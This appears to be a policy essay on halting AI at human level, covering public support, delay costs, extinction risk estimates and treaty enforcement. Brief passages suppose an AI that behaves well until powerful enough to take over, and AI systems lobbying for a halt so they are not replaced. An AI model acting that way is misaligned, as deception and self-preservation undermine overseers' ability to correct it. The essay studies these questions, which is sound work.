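Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. People disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, governments and companies want the benefits, and each developer expects its rivals to carry on if it stops. They add that resisting AI becomes harder as people come to rely on it in their work and private lives. This is a particular problem for a halt at human level, because people would already rely heavily on AI by the time it began.

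An accident might overcome the first obstacle by showing people the danger, and it might help governments agree on what to ban. It would have to be large enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from. People would also have to see that AI had caused it and that a small repair would not prevent another. Accidents that meet all these conditions may be rare, and the small ones that happen more often are less likely to change anyone's mind.

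The attack on Hugging Face met some of the conditions. AI agents plainly carried it out, and it alarmed many people. But nobody died, and a company could present it as a fault in its testing environment. Polls show no clear jump in opposition afterwards. In January 2026, before the attack, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that about 60 per cent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. In late September, 64 per cent of adults said the same about its development. The questions differ slightly, but if the attack had transformed public opinion, the gap would probably be bigger.

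Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, reply to Cappelen and colleagues in the same journal. They doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed in the hope of winning support for a ban that may never come. They also warn that there may be no accident that helps win this support, because a system dangerous enough to kill everyone might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. The first clear warning would then come too late.

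Cappelen and colleagues mention two other ways to get a ban. In one, people reflect on the danger and decide to stop, perhaps for moral reasons, as they did with slavery. In the other, AI systems persuade people to stop, perhaps because the systems don't want more capable successors to replace them. The people in power might also decide to stop because more advanced AI would threaten their position. Such a ban might last a long time, since its supporters would control the government, but it would also be the most likely to cost humanity its future potential.

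### Whether job losses could build support

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, anger about lost jobs could unite trade unions across borders, and the unions could force governments to ban research on more advanced systems. Small businesses might join them. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and it affects many people who would never get involved over existential risk.

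Polls support this part of the argument. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. A campaign about jobs would start with about twice as many worried people as one about extinction.

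Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy depends on job losses coming as a sudden shock. If jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and the unemployed blame themselves for not learning new skills. They conclude that people who want a ban might at first have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

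They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but defend it by pointing out that society already lets firms replace workers with machines because almost everyone benefits in the long run. That reason does not justify speeding up job losses to make people angry, or opposing help for the unemployed because it might calm them. Workers would lose their jobs sooner for the sake of a campaign that nobody had asked them to join.

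The strategy could also increase the danger. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment could give terrorists more skilled recruits, bring authoritarians to power and make war more likely. They suggest that some people push automation forward while others organise the opposition, but this might fail if workers found out. They wonder whether the plan could stay secret, which would be hard because it has already been published in an academic journal.

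Another objection is that AI might become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will not pay for ever more powerful models unless earlier ones make money, which requires businesses to use them. Some automation before superintelligence is therefore likely, but there may not be enough of it, because investors can fund a company for years on the expectation of later profits.

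Even if the strategy worked, job losses would be more likely to build support for a limit below human level than for a halt at human level. Workers would want AI frozen before it could do their jobs, or banned from doing them. Human-level AI could already do most jobs, so stopping there would protect few workers.

The resulting ban might also be hard to lift. If researchers learned how to make superintelligence safe, people who feared extinction would have a reason to end the halt, but people who feared unemployment would not, since a safe machine could still take their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would allow safety research to continue until governments could end the ban safely, but they concede that unions might oppose that research too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent. A movement to protect jobs could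 plausibly cause this.

### Who loses most from delay

Bostrom argues that a delay would harm some people much more than others. If superintelligence could cure diseases and ageing, people who are old or very ill would lose most by waiting, because they may die before it arrives. More than half of today's 80-year-olds would die during a ten-year halt, compared with about one in a hundred 20-year-olds. The poor also have more to gain from a rich future and less to lose in the present. Healthy, comfortable young people gain most from caution, since they can wait and have many good years at stake.

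Many people think governments should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom says this would usually favour an earlier launch, because the worst off include the sick and the poor. Although people in poor countries are younger on average, he thinks they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they tend to die younger.

It is less clear whether the old are worse off than the young, since they have less time left but have already lived longer. Bostrom doubts that the years someone has already lived should count against them. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time.

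The view that most favours the young is that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. The old would then have little to gain from superintelligence, while launching it early could deprive the young of most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects this view because people may tire of old age only when it brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The study shows that old people value their time, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

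Polls do not show that older people want AI developed faster. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 60 per cent of people aged 60 or over thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 70 per cent of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 per cent of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. The polls differ on which age group worries more, but most older people in both were worried. They may not expect AI to cure them, or they may care about more than their own survival.

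### Whether the losers could reasonably consent

People can reasonably consent to a policy that harms them if every alternative would harm somebody else more, and if those who benefit do what they can to make up for it. Suppose a woman of 80 has heart disease that only superintelligence could cure in time. A halt might prevent that cure, but without a halt, a boy of 10 might lose the 70 years he could otherwise expect to live. Many people would think his complaint is stronger, because a halt leaves her with an illness she already has, while launching superintelligence exposes him to a new danger.

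Bostrom would answer that neither path is safe, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. But a patient can refuse surgery, while the boy could not refuse the launch and the woman could not refuse the halt. Both choices bind everyone, so neither side can win the argument just by saying it never agreed.

People also value their children's future. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because young people love their grandparents too and may want to hurry for them. That seems right for people who are already alive, but it doesn't work for children not yet born. Concern for them is a reason for caution, and they have no grandparents waiting for a cure to offset it. But this concern supports a halt only if the halt makes the long-term future better, and an endless halt might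 not.

Others may want to live in a world they understand, where people still make the important decisions. A longer and healthier life might not make up for losing that. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, most people said they would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed this to a lack of trust, which might fade as people got used to the technology. But some respondents may want another person to be responsible for their care.

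The wish for a familiar world does not clearly support stopping at human level. Machines that could do most people's work would already have changed the world greatly, and a lower limit would preserve more of what is familiar. Either limit would also require a dying patient to give up a possible cure so that others could keep a way of life they like, which is a much weaker reason than the survival of everyone on Earth.

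Governments could give a sick person in a poor country better reasons to consent to a halt by sharing the benefits of the AI they still allowed. If they halted AI at human level, they could reserve chips for medical research, test new drugs for the diseases that kill most people, and sell those drugs cheaply in poor countries. Halting AI at a lower level would leave them with less to offer. Governments should also ask the people who would lose most from a halt, because polls of Americans provide almost no evidence of what a sick person in a poor country would accept.

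The length of the halt also matters. A healthy 20-year-old has good reason to accept a ten-year delay if researchers use it to make superintelligence much safer. If the halt never ends, that 20-year-old will eventually be 80 and ill, with no better treatment than human-level AI can provide.

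## What humanity could achieve if the halt never ended

If governments permanently halted AI at human level, people could probably still end poverty and cure most diseases, though more slowly than with superintelligence. It is much less certain that they could settle other stars, or survive long enough to try. A 500-year delay in curing a disease would be a terrible loss for those who die waiting, but it would take little from humanity's potential, whereas a future that people never reach loses all its value.

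### How much tool AI could deliver

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people can do without AGI because they can use "tool AI", meaning AI that stays under meaningful human control. Tool AI includes general systems at human level, narrow systems that far outperform people at one task, and combinations of systems that people can monitor and understand. He writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" without superintelligence. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and better tools would help them do more.

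Narrow AI has already contributed to biology. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted 200 million, according to Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 lecture. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported that a drug it had designed with AI improved lung function in a small trial of people with a deadly lung disease. General models have contributed to research too. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and a checker scores them, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969.

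A computer can check a multiplication method in moments, but doctors need years to find out whether a drug is safe. Superintelligence would face the same wait unless it could predict the results of trials well enough to skip them. In medicine, its advantage over human-level AI might therefore be smaller than the difference in intelligence suggests.

Carlsmith agrees that narrow or less autonomous systems could in principle provide many of the same benefits, but he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes. They could both be right, because a small difference in yearly growth becomes large over centuries. If incomes grew by 3 per cent a year with superintelligence and 2.7 per cent with tool AI, incomes with tool AI would be 75 per cent as high after a century but only 42 per cent as high after three. Growth must level off eventually, though. If it levels off at the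 same income on both paths, tool AI only delays reaching that income, but if superintelligence could lead to a much higher income, people would lose the difference permanently under an endless halt.

If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, Aguirre says, humanity can wait until AGI is safe to build and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefit. This argument works only for a temporary halt. Carlsmith likewise treats tool AI as a temporary stage. He thinks that never building superintelligence would be "a serious mistake" and that permanently going without its main benefits could be catastrophic.

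### Health and poverty

Aguirre admits that curing all diseases and stopping ageing will take longer without AGI, and he considers this a real downside. About 60 million people die each year. If researchers needed 200 years to stop ageing instead of 20, the 180-year delay might lead to up to 11 billion deaths that an earlier cure could have prevented.

People born after a delayed cure for ageing would live just as long as if it had come early. Humanity would miss out on a cure permanently only if no human-level mind could ever understand ageing well enough to stop it. That is possible, since ageing involves many processes that affect one another, but researchers don't have to understand all of them at once. They could repair one kind of damage at a time and see which treatments keep people healthy for longer.

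Ending poverty needs even less help from superintelligence. At 2 per cent growth a year, an income of $1,000 becomes about $7,200 after a century and $52,000 after two. Rich countries reached incomes like these without AI. The main danger is that poor people would lose their jobs to human-level machines before they became rich. Aguirre expects heavy job loss even without AGI, and suggests a basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. Governments would have to decide whether to do this, and superintelligence would not change that unless it took over the government.

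Some people hope to go beyond ending poverty and reach a "post-scarcity" economy, where nearly everything would cost almost nothing. A freeze on chips would make this harder, because machine labour would stay scarce. People could still be comfortable, but they could not each have a thousand machines working for them.

### Settlement beyond Earth

The nearest star is just over four light years away. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach it, and its crew or machines would have to make all repairs themselves. Human-level AI could plausibly make those repairs, since a good engineer could. Superintelligence might design a faster ship or launch one centuries sooner, but the trip doesn't obviously require superintelligence.

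The halt itself may be a bigger obstacle to settling other stars. Settlers there could build unlimited numbers of chips, and inspectors from Earth would take four centuries to reach them. A government determined to prevent superintelligence permanently would therefore have a strong reason to forbid anyone to leave the solar system. Settlements on the Moon or Mars would be easier to allow, because inspectors could reach them within months.

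### Whether never building advanced AI is an existential catastrophe

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, argues that humanity would lose about as much by never developing advanced AI as by going extinct. The argument has five premises:

1. Future people matter, there could be an enormous number of them, and people today can affect how the future goes.
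2. Most of the possible value lies in a civilisation that has mastered biology, settled other stars and made itself safe from disasters.
3. Humanity has practically no chance of building such a civilisation without advanced AI.
4. Without advanced AI, people would stay on Earth, living about as well as they do now, until a natural disaster killed them.
5. Losing nearly all of the possible value for ever is about as bad as extinction.

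Many supporters of a halt accept the first premise, since concern for future people is one of their main reasons for wanting to prevent extinction.

The second depends on whether value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. In the post's scenario, people survive for another 100,000 years and achieve a billionth of what was possible. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, there would be about 10¹³ lives in that period. If value does grow in proportion to lives, a billionth is not too low, because the best future could contain far more than a billion times that many lives.

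If the figure of one billionth is right, the fifth premise follows, because a future worth a billionth of the best one is much closer in value to extinction than to a future worth 50 per cent of the best. But 10¹³ lives is still 1,250 times the number of people alive today, so the premise is no reason to be indifferent between stagnation and extinction.

As stated, the third premise doesn't apply to a halt at human level. The post uses "advanced AI" to mean, at a minimum, systems that can pursue goals, make plans and understand their strategic position, and human-level AI could do all of this. The post gives examples of work that would almost certainly need intelligent machines, such as managing self-replicating space probes, but it doesn't argue that these machines must be more intelligent than people. Its argument is therefore much stronger against the lower limits that MIRI's researchers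 propose. A critic of a halt at human level would have to show that humanity can't reach a great future without superintelligence, which is harder.

### Whether the barrier would be permanent

The fourth premise is the weakest, because slow progress is not the same as none. The post suggests that some scientific projects could take thousands of years without advanced AI. But it also gives humanity 100,000 years, enough for 20 consecutive projects of 5,000 years each.

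A defender of the premise could point to Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Suppose that with a fixed number of researchers, the first doubling of knowledge takes 50 years and each further doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Knowledge would still grow about 21-fold in 1,000 years and 200-fold in 10,000. The number of human researchers may also fall, because *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites research showing that the world's population will probably peak and begin to decline this century. Under a halt at human level, machines could do the work of many of the missing researchers.

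The barrier would be permanent if some necessary step required an idea that no human-level mind could have, no matter how many minds worked on it or for how long. Nobody can rule this out. But people have often made progress on problems too big for any one mind by dividing them up, writing down partial results and building instruments to detect what their senses could not.

Human abilities may also rise above today's level. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if the world prevents superintelligence for several decades, genetic engineering will produce significantly smarter humans. Carlsmith thinks this route would take more than a decade, because researchers must develop the methods and the enhanced people must then work at the speed of a human brain. Another route is to copy human brains onto computers. Carlsmith cites a 2025 estimate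 that fewer than 500 people work on this directly, so a much larger effort could speed it up. But a limit on compute could keep such copies slow or few in number, though it would not stop genetic engineering.

Much smarter people could bring back some of the danger the halt was meant to prevent. Carlsmith notes that they might seek power, as AI might. Progress would continue without superintelligent machines if governments allowed such people anyway. If governments banned them too, humanity might stagnate, but Yudkowsky and Soares guess that keeping people at their present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". An endless limit on AI is therefore most likely to cause permanent stagnation if governments also suppress the alternatives.

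### Why a long delay costs so little

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star could power about 10⁴² operations per second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run

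10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each mind counts as one life per century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also gives a lower figure for people who doubt that minds can run on computers. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

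Bostrom concludes that humanity should not hurry, despite the apparent case for speed in these numbers, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose it 1 per cent of that time. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth at least as much. By this reasoning, a 50-year halt would lose one part in 20 million of the future, and almost any improvement in safety would justify it.

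Unlike a temporary halt, an endless one would permanently forgo the benefits of superintelligence. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the value lost by delaying expansion into space, but writers often use it for the value lost by never expanding. He argues that the loss from delay is small compared with the loss from failure, so his argument doesn't justify a halt that ends in failure. If humanity needed superintelligence to settle space, an endless halt would forfeit all the value of settling it.

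Even a small chance that the halt never ends matters far more than the halt's planned length. Suppose going on now has a 60 per cent chance of success, and a halt that ends as planned would raise this to 90 per cent. If the halt had a one in three chance of never ending, which would make success impossible, the overall chance of success would be two-thirds of 90 per cent, or 60 per cent. This is no better than going on now, however long governments had planned the halt to last.

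If people could settle space without superintelligence, how much they lost by keeping the halt would depend on which lives count. A humanity that kept its limit on compute and filled the supercluster with biological people would have 10²³ of them at a time, a million-billionth of the 10³⁸ minds in Bostrom's higher estimate. Someone who values digital minds as much as biological ones would consider almost everything lost, while someone who cares only about biological humans would think humanity had achieved its full potential.

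*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects that Bostrom's reasoning applies better to asteroids than to AI. An asteroid would leave a dead world, but AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation and settle the stars. This makes preventing an AI takeover less valuable, but delaying AI to prevent one would still be worthwhile unless the AI civilisation would be almost as good as ours. If it were worth a quarter as much as ours, cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of at least 7.5 million years.

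The calculation also assumes that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, so it won't persuade people who care mainly about those already alive. It covers only the time that humanity loses by waiting, and leaves out the risk that something else kills everyone during a long delay.

### Natural and man-made risks

Nature is unlikely to kill everyone soon. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high the yearly risk could be, given how long humans have already survived. With a constant yearly risk μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

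e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, a rate that would have given us about a one in ten chance of surviving until now. If the record of the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years, is a fair guide, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

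Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival could make the risk look lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias using several models of how long humans took to become capable of science. In the simplest model, the bias raised their limits by less than a factor of two. It could make the estimate unreliable only if becoming capable of science took an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which they find implausible. A more serious worry, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins attribute to Baum, is that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. People who rely on power grids and distant farms might cope worse with a volcanic winter than hunters did.

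The record of particular disasters also suggests a low natural risk. Huge lava flows of the kind linked to past mass extinctions happen every 20 to 30 million years, and exploding stars or gamma-ray bursts occur dangerously close to Earth every 250 to 500 million. Eruptions as big as Toba's 74,000 years ago may be much more frequent, but volcanologists doubt that one could kill everybody. Astronomers have tracked 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide and put the chance that one hits Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000.

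Ord puts the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He puts human-made risks far higher. The table gives his estimates from *The Precipice* for the hundred years after 2020, most of them as they appear in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance in a century |
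|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks, such as lasting dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 |

80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives Ord's total as 1 in 6. He warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks even this understates the uncertainty. For engineered pandemics, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's 1 in 30 with another study that calls the chance of extinction "extremely low". In his 2024 lecture, Ord saw less risk from climate change than before, because the world is on a path to lower emissions than he had feared and extreme warming looks less likely.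 He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

The non-AI risks in the table add up to about 9 per cent a century. Carlsmith puts Ord's total for those risks at about 6 per cent and rounds it up to 10, which is roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Nearly all of this risk comes from engineered pandemics and the two vaguest categories. If people could cut the total to 1 per cent a century, the yearly risk would be 0.01 per cent.

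### Surviving for 1,000 or 10,000 years

The next table shows what these yearly risks would mean if they stayed constant. The last column shows how long humanity could wait before its chance of survival fell by one percentage point.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Wait that costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (likely limit on natural risk) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 8,700 years |
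| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 10 years |

At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Even at 0.01 per cent, it would probably die out or lose its potential before then. The scenario in which a stagnant civilisation lasts 100,000 years until a volcano or asteroid destroys it is therefore too optimistic unless people almost eliminate man-made risk. They would need to keep the total risk below about 1 in 144,000 a year to have an even chance of lasting that long.

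Background risk also weakens the case for Bostrom's ten-million-year delay. Even if natural disasters were the only danger, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 would leave humanity about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving that long. The stars would still be there, but humanity would be very unlikely to survive to reach them. A halt of decades may sacrifice little, and one of centuries may be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the danger from AI. A halt of many thousands of years is not worth the risk unless people make the world much safer in the meantime.

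However, the risk could fall over time. If it began at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82 per cent chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe, because the total risk over all time would be only twice that of the first century. Humanity's prospects therefore depend mostly on whether people can keep making the world safer without superintelligence.

Humanity already has some good tools against pandemics. Ord describes sequencing methods that can spot an unknown germ in waste water, better air filters, and ultraviolet light that kills germs in crowded rooms. Vaccines used to take many years to develop, but researchers produced several against Covid within a year. Human-level AI could make all of this cheaper and faster. It could also help more people make dangerous germs, a risk Ord raises about language models, and it would remain in use under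 a halt. Defences might eventually outpace this threat, since clean air works against germs that nobody has seen before, but this depends on governments paying for it in years without a pandemic.

Preventing nuclear war depends less on intelligence, because governments already know that fewer weapons and better communication would make war less likely, and they often fail to act on this. Safe superintelligence might still help them agree, or protect people from the effects of a war. Carlsmith thinks it could eventually make civilisation much more secure, but that it could also create new threats, and that the first years after its arrival might still be dangerous.

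Settlements on other worlds would protect humanity from disasters that strike only one world. Suppose Earth and a self-sufficient Mars each had a 10 per cent chance of destruction in any century, and survivors on one could always resettle the other before the next century began. If the disasters were independent, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 per cent. A war or an engineered disease could spread from one world to the other, so the real benefit would be smaller. But people could build such a settlement with human-level machines and a few centuries of work. It would protect them most against disasters that neither clean air nor a treaty can stop.

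## Whether a halt could be enforced and later ended

A halt preserves humanity's options only if governments can enforce it without creating a tyranny and can end it once it has served its purpose. These aims conflict because broad inspection powers, a small group of decision-makers and the lack of an expiry date make a halt harder to evade but also harder to end.

### What enforcement would involve

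The most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body under it would organise inspections. The treaty would stop AI short of human level, but a halt at human level would need institutions and inspections at least as extensive.

| Step | What governments would do | Existing practice | Effect on ordinary people |
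|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and approve every transfer | International inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities | Small firms might have to use their chips remotely |
| Inspect their use | Post inspectors in data centres, install cameras and measure power use | Two government inspectors work in every US commercial nuclear plant | Inspectors might see private data |
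| Limit training | Approve medium-sized runs and ban large ones | A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | No new general models above the limit |
| Restrict research | Ban work on better general AI, interview researchers and track their jobs | US law makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone produces it | Researchers lose some freedom to publish, teach and work |
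| Answer violations | Impose sanctions, then use sabotage or military force | The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 | A risk of war |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that such measures are possible, not that they would work against AI.

Registering chips requires the least from the public. Inspectors would start with the biggest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could complete a banned training run the fastest. The table shows the paper's figures for how long each cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, alongside the paper's timetable for finding the clusters.

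| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the banned level | When governments would have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty itself is stricter than this timetable, giving governments 120 days to register everything above 16 H100s, though its drafters apparently don't expect anyone to meet that deadline. According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 1,000 of these in a hidden building could complete a banned training run in under two weeks.

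Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so governments could fit cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an owner's declared jobs and check whether the results match. Secure chips that report their own use might eventually replace some inspectors, but they would probably take two to five years to develop. Until then, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

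If AI were halted at human level, inspectors would also need to know what people were asking it to do, since existing models could do forbidden research. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but a worldwide search for AI research would cover far more innocent work, including ordinary programming. Automated filters could spare most people from having a human read their conversations, though someone would still have to decide what the filters should flag.

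### What happens when someone cheats

Under the treaty, a country that another member suspects of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

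Whistleblowers and spies would therefore matter most against the two strongest members. The treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stopped people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might fear superintelligence enough to report it.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to say publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The threat of such attacks might deter a small country, but bombing data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Carlsmith thinks the threat of force may still be needed as a last resort, but warns that the more a halt depends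 on force, the greater the danger of such a war.

The halt could last only if both countries wanted it to. Carlsmith argues that this is more likely than people assume, because a race to superintelligence may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. A country that believes superintelligence is dangerous may prefer to wait if its rival waits too, because its own people would die along with everyone else if its project went wrong.

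In his example, your country faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it races alone and a 60 per cent risk if its rival races alone. If both wait, the risk falls to 10 per cent. To add some invented values, suppose survival is worth 100 to you if your country dominates, 40 if the rival does and 70 if neither does. Assume also that if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
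|---|---|---|
| You wait | 63 | 16 |
| You race | 50 | 33 |

Each side does better by waiting if its rival waits and by racing if its rival races. A side that is unsure does better by waiting only if it thinks there is at least a 57 per cent chance that its rival is waiting too. Verification therefore has to keep each side's confidence that the other is waiting above some such level, but it doesn't have to catch every violation.

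The example fails if one government thinks the danger is small. A leader who thought that racing alone carried only a 10 per cent risk would value racing alone at 90 and would cheat even if the other side complied. Better inspections could still catch the cheating, but they could not give that leader a reason to support the halt.

### Why limits on research are the hardest to enforce

Better training methods would gradually make a fixed limit on compute ineffective, so the treaty would also ban research that made general AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would cover doing, teaching and publishing such research, but researchers could still work on AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. The research ban would probably be harder to enforce than the compute limit, because a large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment, while a better training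 method may exist only in a few people's heads and on a laptop.

Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of many of the most important people. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations likely to break the rules. Governments could also take a gentler approach and pay AI researchers to do other work, as an international centre did after the Cold War when it paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

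But the number of people who might contribute to a breakthrough is much larger. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Suppose governments monitored the 70,000, that 20 of them were doing secret research, and that the monitoring flagged 90 per cent of offenders and 1 per cent of innocent people. It would flag 18 offenders and miss two. It would also flag about 700 innocent people, so officials would have to investigate about 39 innocent people for every offender flagged.

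Carlsmith expects a determined government to deter most banned research at home, because governments already prohibit some work on dangerous viruses and chemical weapons. Verifying that a rival government has no secret programme is much harder, as the Soviet Union's hidden work on biological weapons showed. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research would be "extremely scary in itself".

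Legal limits would also restrain honest governments more than dishonest ones. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government can treat privately produced ideas as secret from the moment they are created. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, and independent courts might deny a government powers that an authoritarian rival would keep.

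### How long the controls could last

Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could reliably prevent world-ending AI "at least for a few years, and potentially for decently longer" by controlling compute. He bases this mainly on the scarcity of AI chips and the difficulty of hiding large data centres, and expects governments could tighten the limits as methods improved.

He doubts that such controls would last for decades. Many countries and companies could eventually build dangerous AI, a new government might leave the agreement, and nobody could be sure that secret research had stopped. Fear of that research could undermine the halt before the research itself did. A government that expected its rivals to keep improving their methods would want to do the same. If it thought the halt would fail within ten years, it might cheat in the third year or never join.

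Scher and colleagues would prefer a halt that could last for decades, but they concede that it may not hold for as long as necessary. Leaders might then have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and lifting the ban to build it themselves. A halt at human level would probably force that choice sooner than the lower limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty would, because secret projects could use human-level machines as researchers.

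Carlsmith's estimate is a judgement rather than a model result, and it depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. It is still a reason to use the first years of a halt well. A plan to spend 30 years breeding cleverer researchers, for example, would fail if the controls lasted only ten.

### Concentrated power

How much a halt concentrates power depends on how governments enforce it. A national regulator need not gain much power. Carlsmith notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration can approve aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can still compete. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator between them, which creates pressure either to merge all advanced AI into one project or to let one country enforce the rules through overwhelming military power. Carlsmith worries most about the second outcome, even if the dominant country is a democracy.

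The MIRI agreement would avoid a single world project, at least at first, but it would give the United States and China enormous influence over everyone else. Each could restrain the other, but nobody else could restrain both. Other members could propose changes, but the council could ignore them and adopt its own amendments without a vote of the whole membership. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips, and members could attack them if they seemed to be building superintelligence.

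The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* explains why a worldwide tyranny might last much longer than earlier ones. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive partly because Stalin and Mao died and their successors chose different policies. People could also see that life was better in freer countries. A world government would leave no freer country to compare with, and technology that extended a ruler's life could postpone the succession.

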